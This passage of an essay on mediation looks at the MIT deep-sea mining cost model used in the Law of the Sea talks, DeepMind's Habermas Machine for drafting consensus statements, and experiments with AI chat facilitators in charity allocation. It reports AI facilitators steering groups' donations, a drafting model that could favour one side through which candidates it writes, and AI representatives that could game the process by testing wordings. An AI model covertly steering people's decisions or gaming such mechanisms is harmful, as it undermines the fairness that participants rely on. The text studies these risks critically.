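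Statistical studies of real conflicts have mixed results. Salamanca cites Isak Svensson's work on civil wars, which found that mediators biased toward the government were effective, while those biased toward rebels had no significant effect. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which a challenger did worse when the mediator was its own ally. Kydd's theory predicts this result, since a party's ally is the one who can persuade it to concede, but the result would also be expected if allies simply have more leverage. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) examined peace agreements from 1989 to 2005 and found that mediators' diplomatic knowledge of the parties mattered significantly.

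Knowledge and bias are hard to separate in such data. Savun measures what a mediator knows by its embassies, trade and alliances, which also give a country a stake in the result. Kydd noticed the same problem with Haig, whose long association with British officials helped him judge correctly that they would fight but also inclined him toward their side. Governments also choose which conflicts to mediate, and may prefer those they expect to settle. An AI mediator could in principle have the knowledge without being allied to either side, so the record of human mediators may not be much help in predicting how it would do.

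Kydd allowed for one kind of mediator that could be believed without taking sides. When neither party knows what an agreement would do, and the uncertainty isn't about the opponent's resolve, an expert with no preference between the parties could tell both of them the truth. Both might choose the expert for this lack of bias. Two AI developers might want such an expert to help estimate how often a proposed inspection would catch a violation.

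## A computer model that rivals accepted: the Law of the Sea talks

In the late 1970s, delegates to the United Nations Law of the Sea conference had a computer model that came close to Kydd's impartial expert. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built it to model the finances of deep-sea mining. Delegations from rich and poor countries used it to examine proposals for charging an industry that did not yet exist, and they eventually agreed on the charges. The model did not draft any text, unlike Carter's team at Camp David.

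### What the delegations disagreed about

About 150 countries took part in the conference, which ran from 1973 to 1982 and covered subjects from fishing to the passage of warships. One of its hardest subjects was manganese nodules, mineral lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the UN General Assembly had declared the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind". The conference planned an International Seabed Authority, which would license mining companies and collect payments from them on behalf of all countries.

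The companies able to mine came from a few rich countries. Developing countries wanted them to pay a lot to mine, and some wanted the money early. The United States wanted charges low enough for companies to invest. The delegations also disagreed about the form of payment. A company could pay a fee before it started work, a royalty (a percentage of the value of the metals it produced) or a share of its profits. A fee brings in money even if the mine fails, while a profit share brings in nothing until the mine makes a profit.

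Official United Nations records (1978) list these financial arrangements among the conference's "hard-core" issues. A negotiating group under Tommy Koh of Singapore handled them. Nobody could say with confidence how much a mining company could afford to pay, and the companies, which knew the most about it, had an obvious reason to understate the amount.

### What the model calculated

J. D. Nyhart, a professor of management and ocean engineering, led the team that built the model. Doelling (1978) described it in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* for companies and government agencies. A user could set almost 200 variables, including water depth, the metal content of the nodules, the distance to port, the price of coal and the share of funding that the company borrowed. From the depth, for example, the program calculated the pumping power, the best pipe size and the cost of both. It did the same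 for the ships and the refinery, placed every cost and receipt in the year it fell due, and subtracted taxes.

The result was a list of yearly cash flows, from which the program calculated the project's internal rate of return. This is the value of r that solves

sum over all years t of (cash flow in year t) / (1 + r)^t = 0

It is roughly the yearly interest the investors earn on the money tied up in the project. A dollar spent early counts for more in the calculation than a dollar received late.

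The team's baseline case was a company that gathered three million tons of nodules a year. It spent about $560 million before it sold anything, then took in $258 million a year against operating costs of about $100 million. Its rate of return was 18.14%. The team then ran more than 100 variations.

| Change to the baseline | Rate of return |
|---|---|
| None | 18.14% |
| Revenue 25% lower | 9.51% |
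| Nickel and copper content 2% instead of 2.8% | 11.16% |
| Two-year delay after the money is spent | 12.95% |
| Capital costs 25% higher | 15.01% |
| No borrowing, instead of half | 15.41% |

The model was deterministic, so each set of inputs gave one answer with no probabilities. Users could see what a fall in revenue would do, but not how likely the fall was.

### A fee now or a royalty later

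To test a payment scheme, a user added each payment to the company's costs in the year it was due and recalculated the return. In the best-known example, India proposed an initial fee of $60 million per mining site, while the United States wanted none. Roger Fisher and William Ury describe this example in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981).

A simplified calculation shows what was wrong with the Indian proposal. Suppose a company spends $560 million evenly over five years and then earns $158 million a year for 25 years, with no taxes or loans. Its rate of return is 19.1%, close to the model's baseline. A $60 million fee at the end of the first year, five years before any income, would lower the return to 17.2%. A yearly payment of $19.8 million during production would have the same effect.

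| Payment | Company's return | Total paid | Value at the outset, discounted at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | $0 | $0 |
| $60 million in year 1 | 17.2% | $60 million | $55 million |
| $19.8 million a year in production | 17.2% | $495 million | $112 million |

For the same harm to the company, the Authority could collect eight times as much money by waiting. Even after discounting, the later payments are worth twice as much as the fee. This is because the company needs a higher return on its money than the Authority does, so paying early is expensive for the company.

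According to Fisher and Ury, the Indian representative reconsidered when he saw what his fee would do to a mining company. The Americans, who had relied mostly on information from mining companies, also changed their position when they saw from the model's results that some initial fee was affordable. Fisher and Ury tell the story to teach a lesson about objective standards, and real concessions are seldom that simple. But in their account, the model's results went against both sides' positions.

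India's proposal was also defensible. The model could not supply the probability that the mine would ever open, but in the simplified example, the fee is the better choice if the Authority puts that probability below about 49%.

### Why both sides used it

The model's origins gave developing countries no reason to trust it. According to the catalog entry for *A cost model of deep ocean mining and associated regulatory issues* (Nyhart, 1978), the team prepared the report for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency. Doelling lists the outsiders who reviewed drafts, none of whom represented a developing country: the four mining consortia, banks, other technical schools, the US Bureau of Mines and the agency itself.

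The model's published description gave a starting value for each variable, and a delegate who distrusted one could change it and see how much it mattered. The team had also developed more than three-quarters of its cost estimates independently of the consortia. Quaker and Methodist groups that followed the conference introduced the model at informal meetings, where delegates could question its builders. Having these groups introduce it probably helped, since a presentation by the US delegation would have looked like advocacy.

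*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1981) examines this case and three other negotiations in which people used models. Sebenius, who had served on the US delegation, concluded that a model that appears independent and credible can do several of a mediator's traditional jobs, such as helping the parties learn, shaping the agenda and suggesting gains for both sides. It also lets negotiators change position because a calculation has convinced them, which is easier than conceding to an opponent. For example, a delegate who gave up $60 million could more easily tell his government that the fee would have left no mines to tax than that the Americans had talked him out of it.

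Nyhart and Dauer (1986), in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention*, call this an "ordained model", one that the parties accept at the outset although they did not build it. They report that many different interests used the model during the talks. They also caution that people may feel less bound by results from a model they had no part in making. Nyhart was judging his own work, and he and Dauer describe their analysis as theoretical and preliminary.

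The subject matter also helped. Fey and Ramsay's problem hardly arises with a question like what a pump costs, because nobody has to rely on either side for the answer.

### Whose assumptions

The Authority can charge more if mining looks very profitable, but even a small royalty seems reckless if profits look marginal. So an optimistic baseline favored the developing countries, and a pessimistic one favored the companies.

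The MIT baseline was optimistic compared with a later estimate. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) also considered a business handling three million tons a year, and estimated a return of about 7% on an investment of almost $1.5 billion in 1980 dollars. Inflation explains only part of the difference in cost. A company expecting 7% would have had little reason to mine even if the Authority had charged nothing. This suggests that the MIT model, though built with American government money, erred if anything in favor of those who wanted American companies to pay more.

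Other assumptions could have led the baseline to understate profits. It included no income from manganese, which made up 26.9% of the nodules by weight, so any manganese sales would have improved the company's position. It also priced nickel, which supplied about two-thirds of revenue, at $2 a pound. A delegate who expected nickel to become scarce could reasonably argue that profits would be higher.

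Even delegates who accepted every input could disagree about what a company could afford to pay, because that depends on the return it needs. In the baseline, the project was worth $36 million more than it cost at a discount rate of 16%, and $24 million less than it cost at 20%, so a company that would accept a 16% return could pay something, while one that insisted on 20% could pay nothing. Choosing a rate is partly a judgment about how much profit companies deserve for taking a risk.

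The model's scope may have mattered more than any of its figures. Its main results were the costs, taxes and profits of one mining project. It did not calculate how new supplies of metal would affect countries that mined copper or cobalt on land, or put a value on damage to the seabed. Nyhart and Dauer acknowledge that deciding what to model means judging what is relevant, and that people who trust a model too much can miss its assumptions. A delegate from a copper-exporting country could find every figure correct and still object that the model left out the effect on that country's economy.

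It also mattered who operated the model. In August 1979 Sebenius and Lance Antrim, a co-author of the MIT report, wrote an informal conference paper analyzing a Norwegian proposal. That same month, the US delegation produced its own analysis of a mixed system of payments. A large delegation with analysts could explore many more schemes than a small one, even though the program would have produced the same results for both.

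### Answering questions and proposing terms

A delegate could use the model to estimate how a 5% royalty would affect a company's return, but the model could not recommend a rate. A tool that both sides use this way can still influence them through what it measures and leaves out, but the parties choose the questions, and the tool does not write the terms.

Koh, who wrote compromise texts as chairman, held much of the proposal power in these talks. In his lecture notes, he describes narrowing the discussion from about 140 delegations to some 30 experts, and then to four negotiators. He lists three of them, from Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan, as representing the developing countries, and the fourth as representing the United States. Most delegations were therefore absent from the final bargaining.

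The conference had a safeguard against a chairman who went too far. Under rules it adopted in April 1978, neither the president nor a chairman could revise the main negotiating text on his own initiative. He had to present the change to the full conference first, and it needed "widespread and substantial support". The model needed no such check because it had no draft to impose. (The same principle, applied to an AI mediator, would mean limiting its role to answering questions.)

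Under the resulting terms, a company would pay $500,000 to apply and then at least $1 million a year. Once it was producing, it could choose to pay only a royalty, set at 5% for the first ten years and 12% after that. On the baseline revenue, this came to about $13 million a year at first and $31 million later. Or it could pay a lower royalty, 2% and later 4%, plus a share of the profits from the mining part of its business. That share started at 35% to 50%, depending on the project's profitability, and rose to between 40% and 70% once the company had recovered its development costs.

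The choice between the two systems addressed a difference in risk. With the baseline figures, a 12% royalty takes about 20% of the company's operating surplus, and 25% if revenue falls by a quarter, whereas a profit share falls along with profits. Both systems collect more in later years, when the money costs the company least, as one would expect from negotiators who had studied the effect of timing.

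Whether the result was neutral depends on the baseline, as it did at Camp David. The initial fee was far closer to the American position of no fee than to India's $60 million. For later payments, the developing countries obtained rates that could reach 70% on the most profitable part of the mining income.

### What became of the terms

The United States rejected the treaty despite the agreement on payments. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, and his administration announced a review of the whole draft. Mann Borgese wrote in *The Draft Convention on the Law of the Sea* that this left the conference politically paralyzed. In April 1982 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Reagan announced in July that his country would not sign. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, 22 other countries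 also rejected the treaty when it opened for signature that December.

Reagan objected mainly to other parts of the seabed regime. He thought the United States would have too little say in the Authority's decisions, and he opposed making companies hand over technology. Sebenius had warned in 1981 that models may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values clash, and he titled the first part of *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) "Agreement in the Small, Disagreement in the Large". The MIT model could help delegates find a payment scheme that companies could afford, but a better royalty would not resolve the administration's objections to the Authority's powers.

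A 1994 agreement, negotiated to bring in the industrial countries, replaced the detailed rates with general principles. Payments must be fair to both the company and the Authority and similar to those for mining on land. The United States signed that agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

The Authority later went back to MIT for help setting new rates, as MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) records. In a presentation that November, MIT Materials Research Laboratory (2022) asked what would make a revenue-sharing system fair. Its suggestions included meeting the Authority's revenue targets, staying within the norms for mines on land and giving seabed mining neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. These aims can conflict, for example if the rates that are normal for mines on land bring in too little to meet the targets.

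This time there were competing models, including one from a Chinese university and one for the German economics ministry. A comparison published by the International Seabed Authority (2022) relied on a presentation and a questionnaire for the Chinese model, because the team making the comparison could not get access to the model itself. Without access, outsiders can compare results but cannot change an assumption and rerun the model, the way delegates could in the 1970s.

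Members were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining in March 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). A year earlier, The Metals Company had announced that its American subsidiary would seek permits under US rules instead, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Concludes Part I* (2025). By the end of the second part of the Authority's 2026 session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules*. They are concerned that so little is known about life on the deep seabed, and calculating royalties can't resolve that concern.

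## The Habermas Machine: drafting statements a divided group will endorse

The MIT model answered delegates' questions, but Koh did the drafting. In October 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published results from an AI system that reads what each member of a group thinks about a political question and drafts a statement for all of them to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports a test of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, and much of the later work on AI mediation builds on or disputes this study.

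The members of a group never talk to each other. Each deals privately with the machine, much as Sadat and Begin dealt with Carter after their first meetings went badly, and everyone criticizes the same draft. Unlike the Americans at Camp David, the machine shows its draft to all sides at once.

### From private opinions to a shared statement

A typical group has five members. Each reads a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" and spends five minutes writing down what they think and why, in about 65 words on average.

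The machine contains two language models, both versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla that the researchers trained further. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. The smaller one, with 1.4 billion, reads one member's opinion and one candidate, and gives a score for how much that member is likely to agree. It learned to do this from rankings that earlier participants had made, using a standard formula that relates scores to choices:

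probability that a member prefers X to Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

If X scores one point more than Y, the member has a 73% chance of preferring X. If the gap is a tenth of a point, the chance is only 52%.

The machine converts each member's scores into a predicted ranking of the 16 candidates and holds a simulated election in which every member's ballot has equal weight. It repeats this procedure to get several winning statements, which the real members rank. A second election uses these real rankings to select one statement. Each member privately criticizes it, the machine writes revisions in response, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revision. A round takes about 15 minutes.

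The researchers also tested versions of the machine with parts removed. According to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper, the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that people endorsed.

### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

Sixteen drafts from one model are likely to include some with nearly the same content. If members voted only for their favorite, similar drafts would split their supporters and a less popular draft could win. The machine avoids this with a voting rule that Markus Schulze devised in 1997, under which near-copies of a candidate do not hurt its chances. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, reports that more than 200 organizations use it.

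The rule starts by comparing the options in pairs. An option that beats every other option head to head wins. Sometimes there is no such option, as when seven members rank three statements like this:

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by 5 votes to 2, Y beats Z by 5 to 2, and Z beats X by 4 to 3. Whichever statement the group adopts, a majority would prefer another.

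Schulze's solution is to compare chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. Of any two statements, the one with the stronger chain to the other finishes higher. X beats Y and Y beats Z, both with 5 votes, so the chain from X to Z has a strength of 5. Z beats X directly with only 4 votes, so X finishes above Z. X also finishes above Y, and therefore wins, because its direct victory over Y has a strength of 5, while the chain from Y through Z to X has a strength of 4.

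A losing statement can change the outcome. If the model had not written Y, Z would have beaten X by 4 to 3. Any rule that follows the majority when there are two options will sometimes have this problem. *Split Cycle* (2020) proves that the Schulze rule, unlike some others, also allows a new candidate to make the previous winner lose even when most voters prefer that winner to the newcomer and the newcomer loses too. A model that writes the candidate statements can therefore affect the result without having a vote.

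### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to mediate. The mediators were trained to write group statements and received a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105. Length affected the ratings, but members still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for it. The mediators were amateurs, so it is unclear how the machine would compare with an experienced diplomat.

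A separate panel of 155 people who had not been in the groups also rated the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The claim in the paper's abstract that people rated the machine's statements more "unbiased" seems to rest on the last of these findings. The panel saw no significant difference in the qualities a party in the minority would care about most, which are whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly and whether they included the minority's view.

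Criticism improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, members preferred the revision to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether members just liked whatever came last, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which some of the later statements ignored the criticisms. Members preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account.

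The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group of five scores 20 when split three to two and 60 when split four to one. The score rose by about eight points on average, as if one member had joined the larger side in every fifth discussion. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

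In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not change. A good statement therefore seems to increase agreement in a way that reading other people's opinions does not. It may not matter who writes it, since groups converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

Most of the 5,734 participants came from a crowdsourcing website, though *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) wrongly describes them all as a representative sample. To get a representative sample, the researchers had the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes citizens' assemblies, recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Their endorsement of the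 statements was similarly high, and agreement rose again. On five of the questions, opinion across the assembly also moved in one direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

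Opinion on Brexit did not move, and the evidence is weaker for the last three shifts in the table than for the first two.

When many separate groups move the same way after using the same machine, the machine may have pushed them. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned more to one side also moved further toward it, and found a small positive relationship that could easily have been chance. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample was small, and the test considered only how far a statement leaned for or against a position. It could have missed a statement that took a middle position but gave one side's best reasons and the other side's worst. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so it is also hard to know how far people would have moved if they had spent an hour thinking about the questions on their own.

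### How much the minority counted

The researchers also analyzed the text of the statements to see whether the machine ignored people in the minority. They used another language model to represent each opinion and each statement as a list of 768 numbers that roughly captures its meaning. For every question they did the same with a plain sentence in favor ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain sentence against, and drew a line between the two. A text's score is its position along this line. They then calculated which weighted average of the members' scores came closest to the score of the group statement.

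Suppose four members are in favor and score 1 each, and one is against and scores −1. A statement that gives all five equal weight would score

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

If the statement scores 0.4 instead, the dissenter has a weight of 0.3, one and a half times an equal share.

The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its weight in the first statement was 0.29, in proportion to its size, and rose to 0.36 in the revised statement. The researchers think the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves some way toward the minority's view.

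These are averages, so no individual member can rely on them. The first figure would still be 0.29 if half the statements gave the minority twice its share and the other half ignored it. The measure is also rough. Scores of people's written opinions accounted for 41% of the variation in how they rated their own positions. A statement could also have the right score but omit the condition the minority most wanted.

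The members' own opinions, however, moved more often toward the majority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. So the machine favored the minority relative to an equal say in the wording, but the majority gained more relative to what people thought beforehand. The researchers found no sign that members shifted further toward the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way. Perhaps the majority often had the better arguments, but the experiment could not show this.

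Later research gives less reason for confidence in ordinary language models. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarize opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten questions, and the summaries consistently underrepresented minority views. The order of the opinions also affected the summaries. The study does not contradict the earlier one, because its models summarized the opinions of larger groups, without a simulated election or a round of criticism. But it suggests that a general-purpose chatbot would be less fair to minorities than the Habermas Machine was. The size of the problem is uncertain because an automated judge scored the summaries. Its ratings correlated with people's own at only about 0.48, though this was much better than the other AI judges' results.

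### Where a true statement can still lean

A system like this could favor someone at almost every step without writing anything false.

Participants had no say in which questions they discussed. The researchers had Chinchilla generate 10,000 questions from 175 examples of their own, then screened them for safety, clarity and potential to stimulate discussion. Leaving participants out of this choice is harmless in an experiment, but AI developers would care a great deal whether the question was about limiting pretraining or about limiting the capabilities of finished models, because it would determine the subject of any common ground the machine found.

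The model that writes the candidate statements learned from statements that 578 earlier groups had rated highly. It therefore learned what sounds like a reasonable compromise to British people who take online surveys, among whom people over 65 were underrepresented. Other people may react differently to the same phrases. A drafting model for talks between companies or governments would also have to learn from somebody's idea of a good compromise.

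The election can only choose among the candidates the model writes. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the system only prevented exact duplicates and did not ensure a representative range of candidates. They recommend that the candidates as a set reflect the range of opinion in the group, even if individual drafts lean one way.

A few mistakes in the predicted rankings may be enough to change the winner. In the example with seven members, suppose the model correctly predicts that two of them like Z best but wrongly predicts that they prefer Y to X. Y then beats Z and also beats X by 4 to 3, so Y wins and X may never reach the members. Some of these predictions will be close to coin flips, but the election counts a member with a 52% chance of preferring X as fully as one with a 95% chance.

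Such mistakes are unfair if they fall mostly on the same people. The 2026 paper warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English or another language. It suggests taking the model's uncertainty into account, asking members to clarify their views when the model is unsure, and letting members see and correct the predictions. Showing members their own predicted rankings would be a fairly simple safeguard, and a negotiator would probably insist on it.

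The machine's voting rule, the Schulze rule, favors majorities. If three members of a group of five have the same favorite statement, the rule will choose it, however much the other two dislike it. Other rules protect smaller factions. For example, rules based on the proportional veto core let a group block a share of the options that depends on the group's size.

Seeking a statement that everyone will endorse also tends to suit whoever is happy with the way things are, because they will not endorse demands for change. Suppose one developer wants a binding limit on automated research and another wants none. Both might endorse a statement that "developers should take the risks of automated research seriously and share information where practical". This would accurately describe what they agree on, but it would also leave the second developer free to carry on as before, as it wanted.

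### Is agreement the right target?

Several critics reject the goal. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra accepts that the results are statistically sound but doubts that people who never interact are deliberating at all. He thinks people build trust and empathy by working through disagreements with each other, and he points out that the researchers did not measure whether members came to respect or understand their opponents. He also worries that people who see the machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically. If he is right, they would be less likely to notice any bias.

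*Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) reports that Habermas also objected, telling the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used to promote the project. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises doubts about the kind of agreement a consensus generator would produce. According to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas did not want people to organize deliberation around reaching a consensus.

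In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues defend a looser idea of common ground, meaning propositions that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they deeply believe them. A statement could record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give the group an agenda for its next meeting. Members might also accept an outcome because they thought the process was fair. On the lack of personal contact, Tessler and colleagues concede that trust and empathy may be essential in some settings, such as resolving conflicts. They add that participants in the experiments usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

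This is a good answer to the charge that such a system must hide disagreement, but the existing machine may still hide it. It learned to write statements that people endorse, so it will spell out a disagreement only if members prefer statements that do. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists premature consensus among the problems researchers still need to solve, and recommends judging these systems by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction.

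Another group of critics objects to the choices that designers make on everyone else's behalf. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design contains an idea of democracy that narrows politics and gives people a secondary role. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, examine a range of tools for summarizing public opinion, from polls to language models, and find that the tools' designers rarely spell out what they assume about representativeness. Revel and Pénigaud recommend treating the results as a compass for the group and warn against making them binding.

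The 2026 paper mainly replies that at least one of these choices, the voting rule, is open to inspection. DeepMind also published the questions and the human feedback data, so outsiders can study what the models learned from. But nobody can look at 70 billion parameters and see why the model wrote one draft and not another. The paper says it is difficult to ensure that errors in the model do not subtly bias the output.

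Zaghouani proposes giving members the means to find out. To learn whether a member's contribution influenced a clause, the system would delete the contribution, write the statement again and see what changed. Members could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and people would have to ratify the final text. To choose between drafts, the system would use a score that covers more than endorsement:

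score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity gives extra weight to minority clusters, and erasure penalizes leaving out important criticisms. Facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree on acceptable ranges for the four weights beforehand. Zaghouani has not yet tested this blueprint. Its advantage is that it brings the designer's choices into the open, but rivals would probably then argue about the weights. A party that expected to be in the minority would want a high γ, and its opponents would want a low one.

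### When the writers are rivals

The participants in DeepMind's experiments had little reason to be insincere. Nobody had to act on the statements, and the pay did not depend on which side did well. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the system assumes people report their preferences honestly. They called for research into how people might manipulate it, and expected some to learn how through repeated use.

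Under the Schulze rule, members can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. In the example with seven members, the two whose favorite is Y end up with X, which they like least. If both pretend that Z is their favorite and Y their second choice, Z beats Y by 4 to 3 and still beats X by 4 to 3, so Z wins and they get their real second choice. Changing the rule would not solve this. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that any ranked voting rule that involves no chance and allows three or more possible winners either can be manipulated or lets one voter dictate the result.

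Rivals could also exaggerate in what they write. Fey and Ramsay's problem applies here, since the machine's only information about the parties comes from the parties themselves. The smaller model predicts a member's ranking from the opinion the member submits, so a company that overstated its objections could lead the machine to discard drafts the company would accept. In the round of criticism, revisions moved toward the minority after it objected. If stronger objections move the draft further, a negotiator has reason to object strongly to everything.

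Tessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. If a developer falsely writes that inspections would expose its trade secrets, the draft could repeat this as a shared concern. A truthful mediator would have to verify the claim, leave it out, or attribute it to the developer.

With only two parties, the election decides little, as with packages P, Q and R. The Schulze rule eliminates any draft that both parties like less than some other draft and leaves the rest tied. The choice would then depend on how the software breaks ties, which few people would think to negotiate over.

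The rankings also omit the no-deal outcome, so they show which drafts a party prefers but not which ones it would refuse to sign. Designers could add "no agreement" as another candidate, but in a larger group the majority could still outvote a company that preferred it, and the company would then leave the talks. The Habermas Machine can overrule people because they lose nothing by it, but a mediator between rivals needs the agreement of every party whose signature matters.

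Some newer research would take people further out of the process. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) explores training language models to stand in for participants, and *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, who have limited time to read and write. Between rivals, each side would presumably send its own representative, which could test thousands of wordings of an opinion to find the one that got the best draft for its side.

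The parties would first have to want an AI mediator. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. Tessler and colleagues call the use of their system in international negotiations speculative, and say everyone involved would have to agree to it beforehand. They suggest it might handle only part of a negotiation, such as the first phase, and leave the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods. In that role, it could identify which principles several companies already share, and getting some of them wrong would do little harm. The companies would still have to negotiate the numbers, where their interests conflict most.

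## The charity experiments: AI facilitators that shifted what groups decided

The Habermas Machine drafts statements of opinion, but rivals must eventually agree on numbers. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes two experiments in which small groups divided real money between charities with an AI facilitator in the chat. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but groups that had one gave less to a particular charity.

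### Dividing $7,200

The 879 participants worked in groups of three, and each group completed three rounds. In each round, members saw three charities from a list of nine, whose causes ranged from eye care in India to rainforests. Each member privately divided a budget among the three, discussed it with the group by text for five minutes, and then divided it again. The group's decision was the average of its members' final answers. The researchers told participants that groups in closer agreement would have more say in how $7,200 was donated, and they donated the money on that basis.

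The first study, with 204 people, compared three small, fast models from 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short prompt to help the group move toward an exact split.

The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Every group had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two facilitation strategies, in random order. The summarizing facilitator recapped what members had said and pointed out where they agreed. The "principles" facilitator watched for six common problems, such as a member staying quiet or the group settling too quickly, and stepped in when it detected one, usually with a question. Both prompts described the facilitator as neutral. One barred it from suggesting allocations, and the other barred it from leading, persuading or introducing ideas.

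### Agreement did not improve

Each round produces nine final numbers, one for each member and charity. They vary partly because the group likes some charities more than others, and partly because members disagree about the same charity. The researchers measured agreement with a rescaled version of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. For three people and three charities, it works out as

score = 100 × (1 − variation between members ÷ total variation)

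where variation means the sum of squared distances from the average. If all three members choose 60/20/20, the score is 100. If one of them switches to 20/20/60, it falls to 33. (The measure has a quirk. Three members who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 score 0, although they hardly disagree.)

| Facilitator in the second study | Average score before discussion | Average score after | Rise |
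|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 |
| Summarizing | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 |
| Principles | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 |

Neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference to the rise. At least half of the groups without a facilitator finished with a perfect score, which left little room for improvement.

The formula treats all charities alike, so it can't detect steering, which is when the facilitator changes what people decide. A group that unanimously moved 60% of its budget from one charity to another would still score 100.

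Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, found an example of this problem in a different task. Over 40 rounds, people and AI agents paired up at random to describe the same abstract shape, and gradually settled on common descriptions. Agreement was similarly high whether AI agents made up an eighth or three-quarters of the group. But groups with fewer AI agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with more used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". These AI agents were members of the group, so they had more direct influence than a facilitator would.

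### Less money for one charity

Parisi and colleagues therefore also looked at where the money went. Groups with the principles facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of their budget than groups with no facilitator, and groups with the summarizing facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. An equal split would give each charity 33.3%. The fund still received $838, slightly more than a ninth of all the money.

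In the first study, groups facilitated by Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than unfacilitated groups did. This comparison is weaker because the first study had no unfacilitated groups of its own. In the second study, the facilitators tended to cause larger shifts for charities that unfacilitated groups disagreed about more.

### How an accurate summary can move a number

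Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and suggest that the cause was facilitators' routine practice of repeating what people have said. Restating an unusual proposal may turn its number into an anchor or make the proposal seem more legitimate.

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just encountered, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

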